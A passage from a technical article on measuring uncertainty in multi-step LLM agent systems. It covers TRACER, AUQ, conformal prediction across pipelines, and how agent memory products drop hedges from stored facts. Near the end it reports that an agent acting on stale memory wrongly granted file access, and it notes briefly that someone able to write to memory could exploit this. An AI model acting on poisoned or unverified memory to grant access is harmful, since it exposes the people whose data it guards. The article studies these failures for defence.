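Choosing good weights requires knowing what tends to go wrong. Duan and colleagues report that SAUP learns its weights with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences with unobserved underlying states. Training it requires runs with known outcomes from the domain where the developer will use it. Obtaining these runs is a substantial burden for a company that has just built its assistant, and the learned weights may not suit a new mix of contracts.

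Zhao and colleagues report that SAUP improves AUROC by up to 20 percent over earlier methods. But when the developers of a competing method tested SAUP on customer service tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, and its average was below that of plain semantic entropy. They had little incentive to tune SAUP, so this result is weaker evidence against it than an independent replication would be, but it does suggest that learned weights do not transfer easily.

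### TRACER: looking for the worst moments

The competing method is TRACER, by Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026). It rests on the idea that a few bad episodes ruin a run, such as a loop or a misunderstanding with the user, and that an agent can sound confident throughout them. Token probabilities alone would miss these cases, so TRACER measures four things:

- *Surprisal*, the average of −log p over the tokens the model wrote, where p is each token's probability. TRACER leaves out common function words, pure numbers and highly predictable tokens.
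- *Repetition*, the similarity between the agent's message and its own recent messages, both in meaning and in wording. Multiplying the two similarities stops a list of similar items with different names from counting as a loop.
- *Tool gap*, the difference in meaning between a tool call and the tool's result.
- *User gap*, the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

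The risk rₜ of a step is the largest of the four, after the developer has multiplied the last three by weights. The score for a run with N steps then combines the average of the K riskiest steps with the single riskiest one:

score = (1 − w) × (r₍₁₎ + … + r₍K₎)/K + w × r₍₁₎

Here r₍₁₎ is the highest step risk, r₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. K is a fixed fraction of N, and w lies between 0 and 1.

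Two ten-step runs show how TRACER differs from an average. In the first, every step has a risk of 0.3. In the second, nine steps have a risk of 0.2 and one has a risk of 0.9. By average risk, the first run looks slightly riskier, at 0.30 against 0.27. With K = 2 and w = 0.5, TRACER gives the first run 0.30 and the second 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.73.

Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer with airline, retail or telecom problems and both can use tools. TRACER's AUROC for predicting failure averaged 0.73 across three models and three domains, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy and 0.56 for SAUP. The largest reported improvement, 37.1 percent, is a relative increase from 0.541 to 0.742 in the airline domain, which has only 50 tasks.

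The choice of four signals probably contributes more to this gain than the emphasis on the maximum. When Tayebati and colleagues added a step's signals instead of taking the largest, AUROC fell by only 0.004 to 0.030 in eight of the nine settings, and by 0.105 in the ninth.

TRACER can also raise an alarm during the run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the retail domain, it crossed its threshold within the first fifth of the run in 97.3 percent of failed tasks, compared with 66.2 percent for semantic entropy. These figures cover only failed runs, so a threshold that every run crosses early would score even higher. Since TRACER's AUROC in that setting was 0.673, many successful runs probably triggered the alarm too.

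In the invoice system, TRACER would miss the extractor's doubt about "50,000", because it leaves pure numbers out of its surprisal. It would also miss the choice between the two companies named "Meyer Ltd", because a database reply that matches the ID in the call shows little or no gap, even if the ID belongs to the wrong company. TRACER is better at detecting conversations that go visibly wrong than at detecting a plausible wrong value.

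### AUQ: keeping doubts in view and acting on them

The three methods so far observe a run without changing it. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUQ, which is designed to let the agent respond to its own uncertainty, using only prompts and no training.

1. At each step, the agent writes its next action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of what it is unsure about.
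2. The system keeps all three in the agent's context, along with the observation, for the rest of the run.
3. If the confidence is below a threshold τ, the system holds the action back. It asks the model, three times in parallel, to address the concerns in the explanation and propose an action again.
4. For each proposed action, the system adds up the confidences of the samples that chose it and divides by the number of samples. It selects the action with the highest result.
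5. If that result is still below τ and the agent has been working from only its most recent steps, the system loads the full history and repeats the reflection.

Suppose the assistant reflects on the $20,000 invoice, and the three samples are "pay" with confidence 0.9, "pay" with 0.8 and "refuse" with 0.95. "Pay" scores (0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.57 and "refuse" scores 0.95/3 = 0.32, so "pay" leads even though "refuse" has the highest single confidence. If the threshold is 0.9, the score of 0.57 is too low, and the system would load the full history, including the extractor's uncertainty about the limit.

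AUQ passes uncertainty along in step 2. Zhang and colleagues write this step as an update of the probability that the run has had no critical errors so far, but the function in their formula only formats the prompt. The language model has to combine the inherited and local uncertainty itself, and nothing ensures that it lowers its confidence by the right amount. The written explanation may help, since the debaters in DebUnc made little use of bare scores in their prompts.

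The experiments used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in percent. For ALFWorld, it also gives the expected calibration error, with a run's confidence taken from either its last step or its least confident step.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | Calibration error, last step | Calibration error, least confident step |
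|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6 | 29.3 | 0.306 | 0.255 |
| Several samples and a vote | 69.5 | 37.1 | 0.185 | 0.178 |
| Doubts kept in context | 65.7 | 31.4 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| Reflection | 72.9 | 38.6 | 0.205 | 0.131 |
| Both (AUQ) | 74.3 | 42.9 | 0.174 | 0.093 |

Keeping doubts in context greatly improves calibration but raises success by only about two points. Most of the additional successes come from reflection, and part of that benefit is due to sampling several times, as the second row shows.

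Adding reflection also makes the final confidence less well calibrated than using the doubts alone, as the last-step column shows. Zhang and colleagues found that reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Successful runs tended to start with high confidence, whereas in hopeless cases the model sometimes became more confident in a wrong plan as it reflected. A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore poor evidence that the model has solved the problem.

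AUQ reportedly corrected 14.3 percent of the plain agent's failures and made 3.6 percent of its successes fail. These figures account for the 10.7-point rise on ALFWorld only if both are percentages of all tasks, in which case AUQ corrected about four runs for every one it made fail.

AUQ relies on the model's stated confidence to trigger the reflection. At a threshold of 0.9, an extractor that reports 0.8 triggers a second look at the contract, but one that reports 0.95 for the same blurred digit does not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence becomes less reliable in models below about 7 billion parameters. The problem may not be limited to small models. In tests with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number.

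### Why a good ranking is not a probability

None of the four methods is designed in a way that guarantees a calibrated probability of success. TRACER's score can exceed 1, since a single token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3. UProp's score mixes entropies with a measure of string similarity. SAUP combines single-step scores in whatever units the chosen measure uses. AUQ's confidences look like probabilities, but the model generates them as text.

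Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is, not which answer is right, so even an exact entropy is not a probability of success. The invoice's 0.78 bits would be the same if "pay" were right with probability 0.23 instead of 0.77.

A high AUROC does not justify treating a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent risk, because AUROC compares failed runs with successful ones and ignores how common each kind is. Suppose a threshold flags 60 percent of the runs that fail and 10 percent of those that succeed. If 23 of every 100 runs fail, it flags about 14 failures and 8 successes, so 64 percent of flagged runs fail. If the company later simplifies its contracts and only 5 in 100 runs fail, it flags 3 failures and 9.5 successes, and the share of flagged runs that fail drops to 24 percent. The AUROC and the scores can be identical in both periods, even though a run scoring above the threshold is less than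 half as likely to fail in the second.

Tayebati and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure in terms of TRACER's average score. Its main condition is that the chance of a breakdown at each step is at most c times the step's measured risk, for some constant c. The value of c is an assumption, and even if c is known, the bound can be too loose to use. With c = 1, K = 2, w = 0.5 and an average score of 0.3, the bound is at least 2/0.5 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

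AUQ scores a run by its least confident step, which has a similar limit. For the invoice, the lower of 0.8 and 0.95 is 0.8, close to the correct 0.77. But if a run needs all ten of its steps to succeed, each independently with probability 0.95, the minimum is 0.95 while the run succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. The low calibration errors in the table were measured on ALFWorld's tasks, and the rule doesn't guarantee them on other tasks.

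To turn any of these scores into a probability, a developer has to fit the score to the outcomes of finished runs on the same kind of work, and refit it when the work changes. Methods with statistical guarantees also start from records of such runs.

A well-calibrated confidence score may also be a poor guide for choosing among attempts at the same question. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes evidence that such scores often fail to separate right attempts from wrong ones. For choosing among ten attempts at the $20,000 invoice, an overconfident score that is reliably higher for the right attempts would be more useful than a calibrated score of 0.77 on every attempt.

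### What the methods cost

The Linux benchmark in Duan and colleagues' experiment has an expected total of about 1,200 turns for 144 tasks, or roughly eight per task. The table compares how many decisions the language model has to generate in a run of eight steps. It assumes the default settings for UProp. For AUQ, it assumes that two steps fall below the threshold and each need one round of reflection.

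| Method | Output | Decisions generated | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Risk score for ranking runs | 8, plus any samples for the single-step measure | Labelled runs to train the weights |
| UProp | Uncertainty score for ranking runs or answers | 800 | Token probabilities, and tools that the system can safely call in ten separate runs |
| TRACER | Risk score for ranking runs, also during a run | 8, plus an embedding of each message and tool result | Token probabilities if available, and labelled runs to tune the weights |
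| AUQ | Stated confidence, and sometimes a different action | 14 | A capable model, but only its text |
| Ten whole runs | Share of runs that end in each decision | 80 | Tools that the system can safely call in ten separate runs |

The low figure for AUQ depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues found the best balance at about 0.9. At 0.95, the agent began to check trivial steps, and computation rose steeply for little additional success. On some tasks AUQ can reduce computation, because early reflection prevents a long, pointless loop.

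Accuracy doesn't determine which of the four to use. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, who developed LProp, each had the highest AUROC in at least one of the eight settings.

### When to sample whole runs instead

The sampling method in the last row of the table approximates the averaging formula by running the whole system several times and counting how often it reaches each decision. Each decision's share of the runs is already on the right scale and concerns the final decision. Sampling also discounts doubt that doesn't affect the decision, without needing a formula, since about 95 of 100 runs on the $3,000 invoice would end in "pay" whichever limit the extractor reads.

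The share equals the system-level confidence only if each module's samples vary as often as the module is wrong. Like semantic entropy and UProp, it misses errors that recur in every sample, so a developer still has to compare the shares with actual outcomes.

If the true share is 0.77, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.13. That is precise enough to detect serious doubt but not to tell 0.77 from 0.9. With the 800 decisions that UProp generates, a developer could instead make 100 complete runs and reduce the error to 0.04. Duan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the methods they compared with UProp measured variation at each step rather than agreement on the final answer.

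Sampling whole runs is the better choice if runs are short, the tools only read information, and software can easily tell whether two final answers agree. It works much better for a decision to pay or refuse than for a long research report, where no two runs produce the same text. Unlike SAUP and TRACER, it also needs no labelled runs to produce a first estimate.

Sampling repeated runs doesn't work when each run changes the world, because an assistant can't pay the same invoice ten times to check whether the results agree. The developer can often avoid this problem by repeating only the steps before the irreversible one. Reading the contract and comparing two amounts change nothing, so the assistant can repeat those steps, count the results, and then make the payment once. If an agent has to send messages or alter records along the way, the developer needs a copy of the environment or a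 method that works within a single run. Among single-run methods, TRACER suits long conversations with customers, and AUQ suits cases where the agent can resolve a doubt by looking again.

With the handoff record, the invoice system does not need sampling. Calling the reasoner once for each limit gives the same 0.77 without sampling error. This is practical as long as only a few uncertain values affect the decision. Ten uncertain fields with two readings each would produce 1,024 combinations, and sampling would then require fewer calls.

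## How to guarantee coverage for a whole pipeline

The confidence of 0.77 in paying the $20,000 invoice is correct only if the extractor's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are calibrated. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, does not require calibrated weights. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90 percent, which is called the coverage. Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the technique assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data. Its assumptions about the data are what make it difficult to use in a compound system.

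### From scores to a set

Suppose someone has checked the payment limits in 99 old contracts. Split conformal prediction, a simple version of the technique, uses them in three steps.

1. *Score.* Run the extractor on each contract and record how poorly it did on the correct limit. One possible score is 1 minus the weight it gave that limit.
2. *Threshold.* Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, for n contracts and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
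3. *Set.* For a new contract, return every limit whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every limit with a weight of at least 0.15. For the contract in the invoice example, the set contains both 50,000 and 5,000. The orchestration code can then run the reasoner on each limit. If the decisions differ, as they do for the $20,000 invoice, the code can ask a person to check.

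The guarantee assumes that the new contract and the old ones are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new contract's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. Badly chosen weights make the sets larger but do not invalidate the guarantee.

The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With 99 contracts, the coverage of one particular threshold varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

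### Why stage guarantees do not add up

Two stages that each cover the right answer 90 percent of the time guarantee only 80 percent joint coverage, because the probability of at least one miss can be as high as the sum of the stages' error rates, but no higher. This limit is called the union bound, and the equivalent limit on joint coverage is the lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bound. To guarantee 90 percent joint coverage, a developer can divide the permitted 10 percent error rate among the stages, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction.

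| Stages | Joint guarantee if each covers 90% | Joint coverage if misses are independent | Coverage each stage needs for a joint 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 96.7% |
| 6 | 40% | 53% | 98.3% |

The higher rates raise every threshold and enlarge the prediction sets. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that the union bound holds for any stages that have their own guarantees. Multiplying the stages' coverage rates, like multiplying step accuracies, is valid only if each rate is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee these conditional rates.

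Li measured how conservative the bound is in a pipeline where a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. With 95 percent coverage at each stage, joint coverage averaged 92.7 percent across six models and two datasets. The two stages' misses were almost uncorrelated on one dataset, but their correlation averaged 0.58 on the other. The correlation was much higher in an earlier design, but only because a fixed table determined the second label from the first.

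The guarantee applies to the set, so the extractor has to pass the whole set to the reasoner. If it passes on only the most likely limit, nothing guarantees that this limit is the right one.

### Combining separate error records

Gong and colleagues, whose experiments showed how badly intervals for a downstream module can fail, also proposed a remedy for numerical modules that nobody has tested together. Gong and colleagues assume that one team has photographs with correct depth maps, another has depth maps with correct overlaps between views, and no one has photographs with correct overlaps. They bound the system's error by the sum of two errors that the teams can measure separately:

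- U, the change in the downstream output when the upstream prediction replaces the correct intermediate value
- W, the downstream module's error on correct intermediate values

If U stays below u in 95 percent of cases, and W stays below w in 95 percent, the total error stays below u + w in at least 90 percent of cases. The method tries different ways to divide the permitted failure rate between the two bounds and keeps the narrowest interval. A second version first groups cases with similar intermediate values, so the interval can be narrower where the modules do well.

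| Calibration for a 90% target | Simulated system: coverage | Interval width | Photographs: coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream module only | 74.6% | 0.78 | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Separate error records | 99.7% | 2.01 | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Separate records, grouped | 94.5% | 1.37 | 90.8% | 1.22 |
| Whole system | 89.8% | 1.10 | 90.9% | 1.14 |

Without end-to-end data, the basic method gives intervals up to 1.8 times as wide as necessary. Grouping removes most of the excess width but weakens the guarantee. Gong and colleagues aim for about ten cases per group, but at the target coverage, the exact quantile rule would give a group of ten an infinitely wide interval. They also found that using too many groups led to coverage below the target.

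An overlap ratio normally lies between 0 and 1, so even the whole-system intervals for the photographs rule out very little. The method also needs a distance between outputs, so it cannot be applied directly to a choice between "pay" and "refuse".

### Retrieval followed by a reader

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the union bound to question answering with a retriever and a language model. The retriever ranks 20 passages, and a calibrated threshold determines which to keep. The language model generates 30 answers for each kept passage, and software groups answers with the same meaning. A group's confidence is its share of the 30 answers, and a second threshold determines which groups to keep. The final set combines the kept groups from all the passages.

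If the first set misses the relevant passage in at most 4 percent of cases, and the second misses the right answer in at most 6 percent when the model has that passage, the final set misses the right answer in at most 10 percent. Any other split of the 10 percent gives the same guarantee, so TRAQ uses 300 questions to search for the split that gives the smallest sets. It then calibrates on another 300 and tests on 400. The table shows the average number of distinct answers per set with GPT-3.5.

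| Questions | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target | 90%, equal division | 90%, stricter guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 21.3 |

The guarantee in the last column holds with 90 percent confidence for the particular calibration set used, not only on average over possible calibration sets. Coverage met the targets on average, but a set of nine or more answers is of limited use to someone who wants a single answer. With the smaller Llama-2-7B, the answer sets for TriviaQA averaged 118 answers at the 90 percent target.

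The experiment also excluded questions for which the retriever missed the relevant passage or the model never produced a correct answer. The retriever ranked the relevant passage in its top 20 for only 75.7 percent of BioASQ's test questions. Even if the model could answer every question given the right passage, the guarantee over all questions would therefore be about 0.757 × 0.9, or 68 percent. Li and colleagues suggest adding "I do not know" to the set when a separate classifier predicts that the model cannot answer.

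The computation is substantial, too. With about 15 passages in a typical retrieval set, TRAQ generates some 450 answers per question.

### One score for the whole pipeline

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the union bound by calibrating all the stages together. It takes the largest stage score from each calibration case and applies the usual conformal rule to these maxima, which gives a single threshold q for every stage. All the stages cover their right answers exactly when the largest score is at most q, so a 90 percent guarantee for the maximum also holds for the whole pipeline.

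Suppose a search module finds the payment clause and the extractor reads the limit from it. The company has checked both steps on 19 contracts, which is too few in practice but enough to show the calculation. Each score is 1 minus the weight of the correct clause or limit.

| Contract | Search score | Extractor score | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a blurred scan | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
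| C | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 16 others | at most 0.50 | at most 0.50 | at most 0.50 |

When the stages are calibrated separately, each needs 95 percent coverage, so its threshold is the largest of its 19 scores. The thresholds are 0.95 for the search and 0.90 for the extractor. The extractor's set therefore includes every limit with a weight of at least 0.10, and for the invoice it contains both 50,000 and 5,000.

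Joint calibration sets the threshold for 90 percent at the 18th smallest of the larger scores, which is 0.70. The set includes the limits with a weight of at least 0.30, so it contains only 50,000.

Both methods guarantee 90 percent coverage. The joint threshold is lower because contract A has the worst score at both stages, and joint calibration can leave out that one contract. If the two worst scores belonged to different contracts, the joint threshold would be 0.90 and the advantage would almost disappear.

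A shared threshold can also be too loose for one stage. If the right clause never scores above 0.2 but the right limit sometimes scores 0.9, a common threshold of 0.9 admits many unnecessary clauses. A developer can reduce this problem by using cases kept apart from the calibration set to convert each stage's scores to ranks before taking the maximum.

Kotte tested PASC on three specialised models that find names in news text, link them to database entries and assign each name one of 18 types. With 1,000 sentences for calibration and a target of 90 percent, the reported joint coverage was 96.4 percent for PASC, 93.4 percent for the union bound and 86.5 percent for stages calibrated separately at 90 percent.

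These figures don't show how often the sets contained the right answers because, according to the paper's appendix, each score was based on the label the model predicted. Conformal prediction needs the score of the correct label. With the paper's method, a confident mistake gets a low score and counts as covered. The experiment also shows no reduction in set size, since the average was 1.083 for all three methods. At a target of 80 percent, PASC reached 76.6 percent. The theorem doesn't depend on this experiment and holds for scores based on correct answers.

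The available methods depend on the labelled data. If only the final decision matters, the developer can treat the whole system as one predictor and calibrate it on cases with known decisions. PASC is useful if someone also relies on the intermediate results, but it requires every stage's score on the same cases. Li recommends joint calibration wherever possible.

The union bound can still be used when modules come from different suppliers and report only whether they passed or failed. In the security pipeline, counting joint failures directly on a large enough labelled sample gave an error bound 13.7 percent below the union bound. Combining separate certificates with an estimate of how often the misses overlap gave one only 0.6 percent below the union bound.

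### What breaks the guarantee

A threshold applies to only one version of the system. Suppose the extractor's top reading is right for 80 percent of contracts, and the set includes the right limit as a lower-ranked entry for another 10 percent. An updated model's top reading is right for 85 percent, but the model gives almost no weight to alternatives, so the old threshold excludes them. Coverage falls from 90 percent to 85, even though accuracy rises by 5 points.

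A change in the data can reduce coverage far more. When Li applied classifiers calibrated on one network dataset to another, the prediction sets never contained the right label, even where the top label was right in 78 percent of cases. At least 96 percent of the sets were empty, which a developer can notice without any labels. Other agents' answers can also reduce coverage. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent when models calibrated alone saw unanimous wrong answers from other agents. Recalibrating in that setting restored coverage but made the sets larger.

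Agents cause a further problem because they choose their own next inputs. If an agent searches again whenever its prediction set contains two limits, the threshold influences which documents it reads next. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that applying conformal prediction at each step does not guarantee coverage for a whole run.

One approach is to freeze the system and treat each complete run as one case, scored by its worst step. The steps may then depend on one another, because only the runs need to be exchangeable. But the calibration runs must follow the same rules as the deployed system, including a threshold that the developer does not yet know. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses a similar circularity among interacting agents by alternating between deployment and recalibration until the process converges. Each round requires new data from the deployed system.

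Stored memory makes cases depend on one another. If the memory holds a misread limit for a supplier, every later invoice from that supplier inherits the error, so 400 invoices from 20 suppliers may provide little more information than 20 independent cases. Testing one invoice per supplier with an empty memory avoids this, but the result applies to the system without its memory. The memory's contents also change over time.

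Free-text answers also need a rule for what counts as correct. TRAQ accepts an answer if its Rouge-1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, exceeds 0.3. It can also group two answers as equivalent if their overlap exceeds 0.7. "The limit is $50,000" and "The limit is $5,000" share enough words to pass both tests. The guarantee would hold under that definition of correctness, but the company could still pay the wrong invoice.

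The right answer may also be missing from the samples. GPT-4o-mini gives a correct answer within 25 attempts on only about 85 percent of MATH benchmark problems, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025). A method limited to those attempts can guarantee 90 percent coverage only if it sometimes abstains, which formally means returning every possible answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) instead estimates the lowest achievable error rate from calibration data and offers guarantees only for error rates above that.

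### Keeping up with drifting data

The most direct response to a change is to recalibrate, which costs a new set of labelled cases, often several hundred. Adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès, adjusts continuously instead. After each case it updates the working error rate αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the working rate changes. With a target α of 0.1 and γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and enlarges the next sets, while a hit raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one case in ten is a miss.

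This approach requires feedback on whether each set was right, and it controls coverage only over long periods. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests a related approach over 30,000 steps, on questions that switch between two benchmarks. A company that processes 100 invoices a month would take 25 years to process that many.

If only the mix of cases changes, less demanding methods are available. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to, but its guarantee requires the classifier to be well calibrated across many groups at once. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds one set of passages that support a claim and another of passages that contradict it. On shifted data, coverage was up to 12.7 points below the target,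 and recalibrating by group substantially reduced the gap for supporting passages.

### An average says nothing about one contract

Even when every assumption holds, 90 percent coverage is an average over contracts. If 90 of every 100 contracts are clear scans with 98 percent coverage and the other 10 are blurred scans with only 18 percent, overall coverage is still 90 percent. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that finite data cannot provide an exact guarantee for each individual input without strong assumptions.

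Average coverage also does not hold for the payments the assistant makes unaided. Suppose half of all contracts get a set of two limits, which always includes the right one, and the other half get a single limit that is right 80 percent of the time. Average coverage is 90 percent. But if the assistant pays automatically only when the set contains one limit, 20 percent of those decisions use the wrong limit.

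The joint calibration of the 19 contracts dropped 5,000 from the set for the $20,000 invoice, although the extractor gave that limit a weight of 0.2. For a decision about this invoice, the weighted list in the handoff record is more informative than the set, provided its weights are calibrated.

Separate thresholds for clear and blurred scans would give each group its own 90 percent guarantee. With only 40 blurred contracts among the 400 labelled ones, the blurred group's coverage would have a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a single threshold based on all 400. The blurred group's guarantee would still hold only on average across blurred contracts.

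## How to write uncertain conclusions to memory

When the run on the $20,000 invoice ends, the system loses the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two limits unless it writes them to memory. A later run may not have the contract or the extractor's samples, so the entry has to include all the information about the uncertainty that a module will need. Many memory products write much shorter entries than this.

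### From a remark to a stored fact

Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "I think this supplier's limit is $50,000. Dana said so last week, but the scan was hard to read." The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists common processing stages, including summarising, extracting facts, removing duplicates and checking consistency. A typical product might handle the remark in four steps.

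1. *Extraction.* A language model looks for facts worth keeping and picks out the limit. The comment about the scan says nothing about the supplier, so the model may skip it.
2. *Rewriting.* The model produces a sentence that makes sense without the conversation, such as "The supplier's payment limit is $50,000." The hedge "I think" and the source, Dana, are gone. The date may also disappear, or the model may copy "last week" into an entry that the system reads months later.
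3. *Merging.* The software compares the new entry with older ones. If an older entry gives $5,000, the new one may replace it. If three employees have repeated what Dana said, the merged entry may look like three confirmations.
4. *Storage.* The software turns the sentence into a vector so that a later search can find it.

Hedges mostly survive when an entry is stored as a vector. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that a simple classifier could perfectly separate the vectors of hedged and confident sentences. But the search uses cosine similarity, which a hedge barely changes. A sentence with "probably" was as close to the confident version as a confident paraphrase was. A search is therefore unlikely to favour a careful entry over a careless one.

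The extraction prompt also affects what happens to old entries. A prompt in *Uni-Mem* (2026) requires the model to record every fact a conversation states, however minor, and to change an entry only when a message explicitly corrects or supersedes it. Under this rule, if a payment limit changes and no one tells the assistant, the old limit stays in memory.

### When a stored fact goes out of date

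Kwon tested this situation with an agent that controls access to files. Early in each conversation, someone mentions that an employee, Alice, is an administrator. By the time the agent decides on her requests, she is only allowed to view files. Mem0 and LangMem, two products that rewrite conversations into facts, each processed the conversations. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the stored entries.

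When the conversation included the correction, both products recorded it and the agent granted nothing wrongly. When the correction happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a fact in all four conversations. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (0.69) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (0.75) with LangMem. According to Kwon, the agent granted every request above Alice's real clearance, so the two rates mainly reflect how many such requests the test contained and don't show that one product is safer.

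In Kwon's examples, Mem0 dated the promotion "around June 19, 2026", and LangMem dated it "last week", which becomes false within days. Neither entry shows when anyone last confirmed that Alice was still an administrator.

Kwon also measured how often each store turned a casual remark into a flat fact. The rate was 1.00 for both Mem0 and LangMem, and 0.00 for a control that stored each message word for word. This measure is weaker than it looks because it counts entries that no longer mention who made the claim, as a substitute for counting lost hedges. A direct count, using Mem0 with four extraction models, found no hedge in four or five of every five entries. But the five test remarks contained no words such as "probably", so an entry without a hedge did not necessarily distort them.

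Results are more mixed in tests with explicit hedges. Zep, a memory product that stores facts in a graph with dates, stored none of 12 "probably" statements as unqualified facts, but it stored 11 of 12 rumours that way. In *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a paper on checking memory entries automatically, a checker flagged 5 of 8 entries that unmodified Mem0 wrote from hedged hearsay.

### Wording matters more than the named source

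To find out which part of an entry affects the agent, Kwon put the same false claim about Alice directly into the agent's input in different wordings. The table gives the share of requests that five language models wrongly granted. A rate of 0.81 is effectively the maximum, because the false claim made no difference to the remaining requests.

| Wording of the false claim | Wrong grants, lowest to highest model |
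|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0.81 |
| Attributed to a user | 0.47–0.81 |
| Attributed to an official record | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.68–0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00–0.40 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00–0.40 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00–0.01 |

Naming a source had almost no effect on the number of wrongly granted requests, but most hedges reduced it sharply. The main exception was "reportedly". GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes repeated the word in their written reasons for granting these requests, but never treated it as a sign of doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the doubt in its reasons in 18 of 19 cases, but still granted the request.

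In a second task, closer to the invoice example, the agent approved expenses against a stored budget that was too high. With the amount stated plainly, it wrongly approved expenses in 38% of cases. Adding "probably around" before the amount left the rate at 38% for two of the five models and lowered it only to 33% and 30% for two others. Stating that nobody had ever reconciled the figure lowered the rate to 5% or less for all five. For an uncertain amount of money, stating explicitly that nobody has checked it seems safer than writing "probably".

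### Labels, warnings and a second source

A developer might prefer to attach a label to the stored fact without changing the fact itself. Kwon tested this with a clearance level that was too high, and separately with a correct one, to see whether the agent could still make decisions.

| What accompanied the stored clearance | Wrong grants when it was too high | Requests passed to a person when it was correct |
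|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| A label calling it unverified | 0.18–0.77 | 0.00–0.74 |
| An instruction not to trust it | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A reliable staff directory | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The label made no difference for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced wrong grants from 0.77 to 0.33, but the agent then passed 74 percent of the easy requests to a person. The instruction not to trust the memory prevented every wrong grant only because the agent stopped making decisions. In the invoice system, this would send every invoice to an employee, so the memory would save no work.

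Kwon argues that a model can ignore a label beside a confident sentence because the label leaves the sentence intact. A hedge within the claim is harder to ignore. However, the distinction between a label and a hedge is not sharp. In the budget task, the label also included a statement that nobody had reconciled the figure, yet GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrong approvals stayed at 0.66. Similar words in the other budget test reduced it to zero. A developer should therefore test the exact wording with the model that will read it.

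Only the directory allowed the agent to decide correctly in both situations. Kwon tested it with three models, and it worked even without a warning about the memory. The directory was always correct by design, so the result does not cover a second source that is itself out of date. For the invoice system, the second source could be the contract or a signed amendment, but not another memory entry based on the same blurred scan.

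Kwon is an independent researcher who built these scenarios by hand, and most conditions contain only a few dozen decisions. The experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in companies. Kwon also warns that someone who can write to the memory could exploit this weakness deliberately, and preserving hedges would not prevent that.

### Errors in extraction and updating

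Larger benchmarks measure whether memory products store the right facts, but not whether they keep the hedges attached to those facts. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 fictional users, each with a conversation of about 1,500 turns, and records which facts a system should store or update after each session. The conversations also contain false statements by the assistant that the user never confirmed. The table gives results in percent, along with those of a later system, *MemReader* (2026).

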